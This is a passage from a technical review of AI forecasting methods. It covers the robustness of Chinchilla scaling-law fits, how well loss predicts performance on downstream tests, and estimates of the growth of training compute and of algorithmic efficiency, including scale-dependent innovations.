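Agreement between Chinchilla's three methods is weaker evidence if a second one is also flawed. Czech and colleagues found that the fixed-budget method gives slightly wrong answers even on noise-free simulated data. The method fits a parabola to the losses, but unless α and β are equal, the true curve is steeper on one side, so the parabola's lowest point lies to one side of the real minimum. With exponents like Chinchilla's, this makes the recommended number of tokens wrong by at most about 5% and does not change the growth exponent.

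Poorly centred experiments do more harm. Researchers have to guess where the loss minimum will be before they train the models, and if their guesses drift further from it as budgets grow, the exponent changes too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of such drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Meta's Llama 3 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

For Llama 3, they recovered the data from Meta's figure and compared the two methods at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute used for the largest version. The fixed-budget method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than the formula method did. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the compute, worth around $1.4 million. When they removed the badly centred budgets and those with too flat a loss curve, the two methods gave nearly the same answer. These figures assume the formula is correct and would change if it were not. Still,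 they show that a 60% error in the token count can waste relatively little compute, because the loss curve is shallow near its minimum.

### Which choices change the answer

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed that the parameter counts stated in the Chinchilla paper for its 50 models all differ from the counts that a standard formula gives for the models' dimensions, by 7.4% on average and by as much as 15.2%. A modified formula, with five blocks of attention parameters per layer instead of four, reproduces 44 of the 50 stated counts. Nobody outside DeepMind can tell which counts went into the original analysis, so Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with the stated counts and with those from each formula. They got about 20 tokens per parameter each time.

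They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed A and shifted the best ratio of tokens to parameters, but that ratio still stayed constant as compute grew. Random noise mainly made the results less certain. Adding a fixed number to every count distorted the results more, because a fixed number is a larger share of a small model's count and so changes the slope. As they varied this number from about −40 million to +40 million, α rose from 0.20 to 0.48. Leaving out embedding parameters, as OpenAI did in 2020, is an error of this type.

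These results are good evidence that miscounted parameters did not produce the 20-to-1 ratio. They cannot rule out other problems, since every refit used the same recovered training runs and the same formula.

Li and colleagues varied more of the training and fitting procedure, using the recovered Chinchilla data, Porian and colleagues' runs and their own models of up to 1 billion parameters. Using one learning rate for all model sizes, instead of tuning it for each, gave very different scaling laws. Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count also changed the result substantially for Porian and colleagues' models, but leaving them out of the compute count made little difference.

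The fitted law also depended on the range of models included. When Li and colleagues kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, it gave an optimal ratio below 18 at large compute budgets, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it gave one above 22. A researcher who expects a certain ratio and trains models around it may therefore get that ratio from the fit.

Among the purely numerical choices, the starting values had the clearest effect. On the recovered Chinchilla data, a fitting program that started from the published constants returned almost the same constants, even though a search from 4,500 starting points found a better fit. Changing the measure of fitting error had a smaller effect, but the recommendations still varied widely. Most fitting programs agreed, and the exceptions followed no obvious pattern.

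### Whether the formula has the right shape

All these refits assume that the penalty for a small model and the penalty for limited data simply add up. If so, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta and found that larger models gain more from extra data. They proposed a formula with one additional constant, k:

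L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. They found values of k between 0.31 and 0.45 on Farseer, a public collection of 404 training runs, and on 134 runs of their own. They then fitted both formulas to part of each dataset and predicted the losses of runs outside the fitted range. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss, with the Chinchilla formula first.

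| Dataset | Larger models | More data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 1.48 and 0.47 | 1.98 and 0.88 | 2.46 and 2.31 |
| Meta's own runs | 0.83 and 0.39 | 1.44 and 0.58 | 5.17 and 0.70 |
| Recovered Chinchilla data | 1.16 and 1.28 | 0.63 and 0.51 | not tested |

The new formula is clearly better on the two newer datasets, although the "both" column relies on only seven Farseer runs and three of Meta's. Within the fitted range, the Chinchilla formula had an R² above 0.99 on both datasets, so the good fit did not reveal its errors outside that range. On the original Chinchilla data, the extra constant hardly helps. Videau and colleagues suggest that the datasets may disagree partly because the developers chose learning rates and batch sizes differently.

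The choice of formula has a large effect on the recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters for big models. For Farseer at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula gives about 380 tokens per parameter, while the new formula and two estimates that assume no formula give 20 to 40. These figures are extrapolations to almost 5,000 times the compute of the largest run in the main Farseer grid. Under the new formula, the best ratio falls as compute grows on Farseer but rises on Meta's own runs.

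Other recent work is similarly mixed. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) derives from theory that the exponents for model size and data are both one third, so the best model size grows as C^0.5, and reports that the Chinchilla and Farseer data both agree with this. But the formula-free estimates in *Skaling* imply that the best model size grows as about C^0.57 for the same Farseer runs. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a law that includes batch size, and finds that its best model sizes match those of a directly fitted Chinchilla formula only over a small range of compute. The paper gives this as a reason not to use its law to divide compute between model size and data.

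The irreducible loss, E, is also less certain than its published error bars suggest. The Chinchilla paper estimated it at 1.69, and Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Videau and colleagues got 1.91 by fitting the same formula to the recovered data in a slightly different way, and 1.85 with their new formula. On the Farseer data, changing the formula reduced their estimate of E from 0.45 to 0.03, though they do not believe the loss can really fall that close to zero. None of the runs is large enough for the loss to level off, so the data cannot separate a fixed floor from a penalty that shrinks very slowly. Any forecast that depends on how close models are to the floor is therefore uncertain too.

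### When 20 tokens per parameter is the wrong ratio

The 20-to-1 ratio leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training and assumes that enough fresh text is available. Besiroglu and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's researchers found that the best ratio was lower for higher-quality data.

The corrected formula shows how much extra training a smaller model needs to match the loss of a larger one. At Chinchilla's compute, the best size is 73 billion parameters. A model half that size can reach the same loss if it trains on 2.5 times as many tokens, or about 93 per parameter. Training it takes 26% more compute, but running it takes half as much per token, so it uses less compute in total after about 2.1 trillion tokens of use, which a popular product can easily exceed. A model a quarter of the original size would need about 4.5 times the training compute.

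Developers now train many models on far more tokens per parameter than the compute-optimal ratio. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 models. Among standard models, the median was about 6,800 tokens per parameter for those below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 for those from 1 to 10 billion, and 210 for those from 10 to 100 billion. Czech and colleagues say that developers still often train the largest models near the compute-optimal ratio, and these are the models that matter most for forecasts of dangerous capabilities. For the rest, that ratio is mainly a reference point for measuring how much extra training a developer chose.

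*Scarce data.* The opposite happens when a developer runs out of text. With 5 trillion tokens and a ratio of 20, the largest useful model has 250 billion parameters, and the Chinchilla law has no advice on how to spend any further compute. One option is to train on the same text several times. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, start from an existing formula for this case:

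L = E + A/N^α + B/(UR)^β + P(R − 1)^δ · (N/U^γ)^κ

U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes through them. The last term penalizes overfitting. It is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes, a larger model or less text. When researchers used earlier versions of this approach to plan training, the predicted loss eventually rose as they added compute.

Baron and colleagues avoided this in two ways. They increased *weight decay*, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and limits overfitting, for larger models and more passes over the data. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions (*ensembling*). With 100 million tokens of text, the older recipe reached its lowest loss, 3.35, at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Their recipe reached 3.27 with the same compute and less than 3.20 with ten times as much.

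*Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them* (2026), from Q Labs, the company behind much of this work, extended the law to 5 trillion tokens and 10²⁹ FLOP. At that scale, the law gives about 7,000 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla law does for the same amount of text, or more than 300 parameters per token. This total covers all the models in the ensemble.

Baron and colleagues' experiments support the general claim that larger models with strong weight decay do better when text is limited and compute is not. The figure of 7,000 is much more speculative, because they used at most 400 million different tokens, 12,500 times fewer than in the extrapolation, and checked their predictions at no more than 16 times the compute used for fitting.

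## Whether lower loss predicts better performance on tasks

Scaling laws predict only loss, so forecasters often need two steps to estimate a future model's abilities. They first use a scaling law to predict the model's loss from its training compute. They then convert that loss into a test score, using a second curve fitted to the losses and scores of existing models. The second curve is often S-shaped, because scores start near the level of random guessing and can't go above 100%.

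If the curve from loss to score is wrong, even a perfect prediction of loss gives the wrong score. Where that curve is steep, a small error in the loss also becomes a large error in the score. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025) fitted curves to smaller models and used them to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Two versions of the two-step method, which predicts loss from compute and then score from loss, missed by 6.4% and 6.7% of the score on average, while a single formula from compute to score missed by 2.0%. The two-step curves had fit the smaller models well, with an average R² of 0.94 and 0.97. The size of the single formula's advantage is uncertain, because the paper's breakdown by test puts that formula's average error at 4.7%.

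### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

In 2022, many researchers doubted that task performance could be forecast at all, because some abilities seemed to appear suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not. It concluded that nobody could predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. This meant that a dangerous ability might arrive without warning.

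In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) traced many of the jumps to how researchers scored the answers. In BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. One rule gives credit only for an exact match with the target text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

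Suppose a correct answer is 20 tokens long, and the loss on each token halves every time the model gets ten times larger. The model gets one token right with probability e^(−loss), so if the tokens are independent, it gets all 20 right with probability e^(−20 × loss).

| Model size | Loss per token | Chance of each token being right | Average wrong tokens out of 20 | Chance of the whole answer being right |
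|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 53% | 9.5 | 0.0003% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 73% | 5.5 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.16 | 85% | 3.0 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 92% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 96% | 0.8 | 45% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by a little under half at every step. But on a test with 100 questions, the two smallest models would probably score zero and the next three about 4, 20 and 45, as if a new ability had suddenly appeared. An error in the predicted loss can also become a larger error in the predicted score. If a forecaster predicts a loss of 0.10 for the fourth model instead of 0.08, the predicted score is 14% instead of 20%. For an answer of 200 tokens, the same error would make the predicted score 55 times too low.

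Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3 models, which they asked to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. As the models got larger, exact-match scores jumped, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest models did better than chance.

This explains many of the jumps, but they can still be harmful. A model's usefulness can rise suddenly even if its error rate falls smoothly, because a program with one wrong token may not run. Scoring with partial credit and using larger tests can give earlier warning of these jumps.

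A further problem with multiple-choice tests is that the score depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the right one (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*). Suppose a small model gives the right option a probability of 10% and the most tempting wrong one 5%, while a larger model gives them 20% and 25%. The larger model has a lower loss on the right answer but gets the question wrong.

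On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. That share fell to 40% once the calculation included the probabilities of the wrong options. Scoring each answer as right or wrong weakened the link further. The Brier score, a partial-credit measure that had smoothed out jumps in the 2023 paper, did not restore the link. A smooth average can therefore hide a lot of unpredictable change on individual questions.

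### How many tests follow a simple trend

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked how often test scores follow a simple curve as loss falls. They went back to results on 46 tests that Gadre and colleagues had published in 2024. They called a test predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, for example

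score = a·e^(c·x) + b,

where x measures the model's loss on a sample of text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 tests qualified, or 39%. Of the other 28, nine had no trend, seven were too noisy, six changed direction, four got worse as loss fell, and two rose suddenly.

They also found that ordinary choices could reverse a trend. To compare models trained on different text, researchers have to measure all their losses on the same sample. On CoQA, a test of questions about a passage, models trained on the RedPajama collection did better for a given loss than models trained on the C4 collection when the sample came from C4. When the sample was computer code, the order reversed. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another group's, which used different prompts, model details and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ,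 a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in Gadre and colleagues' results but not in the other group's, because that group's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

The 39% figure is unreliable. Zachary Robertson (2025), in *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, pointed out that Lourie and colleagues had set no numerical limit for how close to the line a test's results had to be to count as predictable. He gave the 46 plots to OpenAI's o3 model with three sets of instructions, one of which he ran twice. With the strictest instructions, o3 classified only three tests as predictable. According to the labels in his table, it classified 23, 24 and 30 as predictable in the other runs, and the counts of 24 and 30 came from identical instructions.

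An AI model's reading of a plot is not a reliable standard either. Three of the four runs accepted the tests with sudden rises, even though such rises are hard to forecast before they begin. But in Robertson's table, Lourie and colleagues and all four AI runs rejected the same 16 tests. About a third of the tests therefore fail by every standard tried, though the exact share that is predictable depends on the judge. Robertson also accepts the examples of reversed trends, which do not depend on the 39% figure.

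Some of the plots may be irregular because the tests were faulty. The software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their runs had the wrong answer key for SIQA, a test that Robertson lists as noisy.

### Predictions made in advance

Robertson and Lourie and colleagues judged plots of existing results. It is harder to fit a curve to small models and then predict a larger model's score. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known attempt. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

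OpenAI also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python programs. It registered these predictions before GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and assumed that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate would fall as a power law in compute. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

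This is strong evidence that some abilities are predictable over a large range. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, because pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate when small models almost never succeed. Forecasts of dangerous abilities are often about such tasks. GPT-4 also reversed a trend on a test called Hindsight Neglect, on which earlier models had done worse as they got larger.

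More recent work has tested more tasks, usually over shorter ranges. Krajewski and colleagues assumed that

−log(score) = A/C^α,

with separate constants for each test and an adjustment for random guessing. Across twelve tests, their predictions for larger models missed by two percentage points on average. The largest miss was 5.6 points, on the school maths problems of GSM8K.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict the largest Pythia model's results on GSM8K, where a model has to write out its own solution, from those of smaller Pythia models. Predictions from compute became reliable only when the fit included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. When the fit instead used the probability a model assigns to a written reference solution, the fitted constants were stable over a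 factor of about 100,000. However, the predictions were not clearly better, and a forecaster would first have to predict that probability for a model that does not exist yet.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network instead of choosing a formula. The network learns from the records of many public models to predict a model's later scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves. Because it needs a model's early scores, it is better suited to predicting the rest of a training run than to forecasting a model that nobody has started to train.

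### Reinforcement learning

Developers now follow ordinary training (*pretraining*) with large amounts of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Since the aim is no longer to predict text, researchers fit curves to the pass rate instead of the loss. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-shaped formula:

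R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute at which the pass rate has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

This curve, fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Three repeated runs of the same method gave ceilings that varied by about 0.02. But different methods had different ceilings, and in one experiment, doing the last layer's arithmetic more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one training method, and later methods may exceed it.

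Khatri and colleagues mainly measured success on maths problems held back from the training set, which were new to the model but very similar to the problems it trained on. In runs with small batches, scores on outside tests stalled while scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, checked predictions on a wider range of tests. They fitted both the S-shaped formula and a straight line against the logarithm of compute to two training runs, then continued the runs to almost twice the compute. Both formulas had an average R² above 0.99 within the fitted range. Beyond it, the maths-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run on maths and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Predictions were accurate for maths but less reliable for coding and planning. The same maths training also moved two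 base models' scores in opposite directions on many tests outside maths.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that models with lower pretraining loss consistently did better after reinforcement learning. Loss predicted these scores more closely than it predicted scores before reinforcement learning. Their evidence on performance ceilings is more limited, because they could determine the full S-shaped curve only for models with 20 million parameters.

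### When the second step can be trusted

Loss is a good guide to ability when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models with the same loss had similar abilities, even when their designs varied at random, if the mix of training text was fixed. The relationship between loss and ability differed greatly between tasks, and lower loss did not always mean higher ability. Equal loss guarantees much less when other things change. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with nearly identical loss differed substantially on tasks. Models that Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4 web text performed at chance level on code and maths, although their scores on general questions improved predictably.

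The smaller models also need to succeed at the task often enough to measure. Krajewski and colleagues dropped results within five percentage points of random guessing, and found that predictions were fragile below a minimum amount of compute, which differed for each test. This may explain why some tests in Lourie and colleagues' sample showed no trend, including law-school admission questions that small models can hardly answer.

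Under these conditions, it is reasonable to predict the score of a model trained with ten times the compute, especially an average score over many tests. The GPT-4 predictions show that forecasting across a 1,000-fold increase in compute is sometimes possible, but they are one success by a developer that controlled the whole training process and chose which problems to include.

Forecasts of dangerous abilities usually fall outside these conditions, because they concern tasks that current models rarely complete and future models that will be trained on different data with different methods. In such cases, a forecast of lower loss is good evidence that models will improve in general, but weak evidence about when they will gain a particular ability. METR's time horizons measure ability directly instead of inferring it from loss.

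## Estimates of growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency

A scaling law gives the loss for a certain amount of compute. To estimate when models will reach that loss, many forecasters multiply the growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency to get the growth rate of effective compute.

Errors in the two rates multiply as well. Suppose a forecaster assumes that compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 760,000-fold in five years. The five-year figure is three times too high if compute grows only fourfold a year, almost eight times too high if efficiency only doubles each year, and 23 times too high if both are true. The effect on dates is smaller. With both errors, effective compute would reach the forecast level after six and a half years instead of five.

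### Revisions to the growth of training compute

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis better known as *AI and Compute*, estimated the compute used to train 15 AI systems. Between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017, training compute rose 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. OpenAI chose well-known systems that used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to make an estimate. It aimed to estimate each figure to within a factor of two or three, a small error compared with a 300,000-fold rise.

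The trend of training compute doubling every 3.4 months did not continue. In 2021, Lyzhov added seven newer models and found that GPT-3, the largest of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At the earlier rate, compute would have grown more than 500-fold between the two. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) mentions a report from the same year that still used the 3.4-month figure to project training costs.

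Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 systems, going back to 1952. For ordinary-sized models since 2010, they found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months. Starting in 2012 instead made almost no difference. But when they looked only at 2012 to 2017, roughly the period OpenAI had covered, their larger dataset gave a doubling time of 3.7 months, so OpenAI's small sample was not the main reason for its faster estimate.

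Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations for the slower growth. Growth may have slowed after 2017, or a few companies may have begun spending far more in late 2015, creating a separate group of very large models. In the second case, a single line fitted to both groups would be too steep, because the AlphaGo programs sit at the end of OpenAI's period. They preferred this explanation and found that compute for the very large models doubled only every 9.9 months. However, they had first sorted the models by intuition and justified the split with a statistical threshold afterwards. They also warned that the slower growth could be noise.

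| Estimate | Models counted | Period | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 prominent systems | 2012–2018 | 3.4 months | 205,000 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 ordinary-sized models | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 1,500 times |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 very large models | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 67 times |
| Epoch AI | Largest language models | 2020–2026 | 5.2 months | 3,000 times |

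The last row is the latest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. It corresponds to fivefold growth a year, with a 90% interval of four to six times. The slower growth among very large models therefore did not last, if it was ever real. A forecaster who relied on that slower rate in 2022, reasoning that the largest models matter most, would have badly underestimated compute growth over the next few years.

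The recent figure is much less sensitive to such choices. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) found growth of four to five times a year for notable models, for the largest models, for the top language models and for the top models within leading companies. In another analysis, Epoch AI got similar growth rates when it counted the top 5, 10 or 15 models and when it started the trend in 2017, 2018 or 2019. The main weakness is the data, because outsiders have to guess the compute of many recent models.

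Past growth may not continue, even if the estimate is right. According to Epoch AI, about a third of the growth since 2018 came from longer training runs. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and the largest models will reach that limit around 2027 on current trends. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is also growing more slowly than training compute, at 2.5 times a year, down from about six times in 2023. If both keep growing at their current rates, the largest training runs will take up a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI still expects its trends to continue through 2030.

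### How researchers infer algorithmic progress

Efficiency is harder to measure than compute, because researchers have to work out how much compute an older method would have needed to match a newer one. The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They took the Chinchilla formula and let parameters and tokens become more effective every year:

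L = (A/N^α) · e^(−a·t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b·t)

Here t is time in years, and a and b measure how fast each part of the loss falls when model size and data stay the same. The researchers left out the irreducible loss because they could not estimate it precisely from their data.

The doubling times follow from the fitted constants. Doubling the data divides the second term by 2^β. The term also shrinks by a factor of e^(b·t) over t years, so the same reduction takes (β/b) · ln 2 years. The same calculation with α and a gives the doubling time for parameters. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two growth rates add. For example, if parameters and data each doubled in effectiveness every 16.8 months, compute efficiency would double every 8.4 months.

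Ho and colleagues estimated the 8.4-month doubling time from about 200 papers' results on three standard collections of text, plus some tests of their own. They had usable data for 231 models but included at most three from any paper. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result.

The 95% interval for the doubling time of training efficiency runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Over five years, training becomes 140 times more efficient at the central estimate, 10,000 times at the short end of the interval, and 18 times at the long end. When the researchers pooled their ten best formulas, which captures some of the error from the choice of analysis, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months.

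They also extrapolated the trend across 2014 to 2023, which gave a total efficiency gain of about 22,000-fold. But their data contained no gain as large as 10,000-fold, and they warned that some methods may help only at certain scales. Versions of the formula with exponents that changed over time predicted the data almost as well as the one they chose, so the data could not show whether better methods save the same share of compute in every run or a larger share in larger runs.

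*Bias from developers' choices.* The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) shows that this assumption can bias the estimate in either direction. If developers with better methods also use more data, the fit attributes some of the improvement to the data and underestimates algorithmic progress. In one such simulation, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5%. If better methods let developers use less data, the fit overestimates progress, and in a simulation of this case the same 45% appeared as 93%.

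Whitfill roughly gauges the size of the problem by comparing two estimates of β, the exponent for data. Experiments with fixed methods put it at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues got about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress is b/β, so the lower value could make it nine times too fast. The error is probably smaller than that, because leaving out the irreducible loss shrinks b in roughly the same proportion as β, and much of the error cancels. Whitfill also says that the two values of β could differ for many other reasons.

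### An innovation that helps large runs more

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates a scale-dependent innovation with made-up numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which only some of a model's parameters process each token. In this example, the design reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

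A small difference in exponents is enough to produce this pattern. Suppose excess loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.09) for the old design and C^(−0.10) for the new one. To match the new design trained with compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^(0.10/0.09), or about C^1.11. The compute saving therefore grows as C^0.11, which is 29% for every tenfold increase in compute.

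| Compute of the new design | Compute the old design would need, relative to the new |
|---|---|
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.1 times |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 1.4 times |
| 10²² FLOP | 1.8 times |
| 10²³ FLOP | 2.4 times |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.1 times |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.0 times |

If compute grows fivefold a year, efficiency measured by comparing new models with the old design will appear to improve by about 20% a year, even with no further inventions. If compute stops growing, this apparent progress will stop too.

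### Gundlach and colleagues' experiments

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which innovations had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They began with *ablations*, experiments that remove a component of a model or replace it with an older version and measure how much more compute the model then needs to reach the same loss. They tested changes such as newer optimizers and learning-rate schedules on small models, and most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

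The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM, the leading design before 2017, gives a total gain of 21.7 times, but all the changes together gave only 7.9 times. Including published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raises the total to 76 times, which is still about 290 times too small.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how different designs improve with compute, using models of 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The excess loss fell with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and 0.067 for the LSTM. A Transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the later changes they tested had little effect on the exponent. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one.

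Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10²² FLOP, gives the following gains:

| Source of the gain | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times |
| Replacing Kaplan's advice on model size with Chinchilla's | 3.7 times |
| Everything else | 2.6 times |
| Total | 3,360 times |

The total is 15% of the 22,000-fold gain, or 81% in logarithmic terms. By the latter measure, the first two rows account for 88% of the reproduced gain, and both depend on scale. The agreement with the earlier estimate is somewhat weaker than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues cover 2012 to 2023, while the 22,000-fold gain starts in 2014. Over their longer period, an 8-month doubling time would give a gain of about 93,000-fold, while their total implies a doubling time of about 11 months.

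The finding that gains are small in small runs is fairly well supported, since most of it comes from direct measurement. The figures for large runs are much less certain because they extrapolate over about five powers of ten. The 95% intervals for the exponents are no wider than ±0.001, but changing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% can put the total gain anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times. Researchers have also spent years learning how to train large Transformers, and LSTMs might do better with similar effort.

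The second row of the table counts the correction of Kaplan's mistaken scaling law as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues do the same, and estimate that it reduced the compute needed for the largest models of the time by a factor of two to four. Counting it is reasonable when describing past progress, since developers did get more from their compute, but they can't correct the same mistake again. The figure of 3.7 uses the Chinchilla formula's original constants, but with the corrected ones it would be about 2.3.

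Gundlach and colleagues show that the estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. They consider increasingly large Transformers that all use mixture of experts, which they assume halves the compute needed at every scale. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but doesn't grow compared with ordinary Transformers, because that gain is always a factor of two. So if a forecaster uses a scaling law for Transformers but multiplies compute by a gain measured against LSTMs, they count part of the improvement twice.

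### If compute stops growing

Scale dependence matters less to forecasts in which compute keeps growing at its past rate, because old innovations then keep becoming more valuable as they did before. It matters more if chip supply, cost or regulation slows that growth. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the same experiments, estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as compute actually grew, but only every 13 months for runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to Transformers. Forethought also cites two studies in which the savings from mixture of experts grow with compute, reaching a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP in one and a factor of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other. If those studies are right, more of the past progress depended on scale than Gundlach and colleagues assumed.

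This issue matters most for a *software intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own methods faster and faster while compute stays nearly constant. Models of this process often compare past growth in efficiency with past growth in research effort. If growing compute produced much of the efficiency gain, this comparison makes research effort look more productive than it was. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available training compute.

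Davidson agrees that this makes an explosion less likely, but thinks the effect is small because AI companies probably measure progress every few months, against their own recent methods. In his example, again with invented numbers, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company can use the 2026 methods to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that model, the gain is 2.5-fold.

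More frequent comparisons leave less time for compute to grow in between. In the mixture-of-experts example above, with compute growing fivefold a year, an annual comparison overstates the original saving by about 20% and a quarterly one by about 5%. In later comparisons, the older method already includes the innovation, so its growing benefit no longer counts as new progress.

This is a good answer for figures that companies calculate in this way, but not for estimates that cover many years, such as the 22,000-fold gain. Davidson is also guessing how companies measure progress, and asks them to publish the data needed to check. Frequent measurement also doesn't show how many innovations researchers would find without larger training runs. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

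### The range of current estimates

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 estimate, gives a best guess of tenfold algorithmic progress a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. The guess is his personal view, not an official Epoch AI forecast, and it includes *post-training*, the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner, which the 2024 study left out. Ho reports that Whitfill found a bug in the study's code that made little difference, and that updated data widened the study's 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

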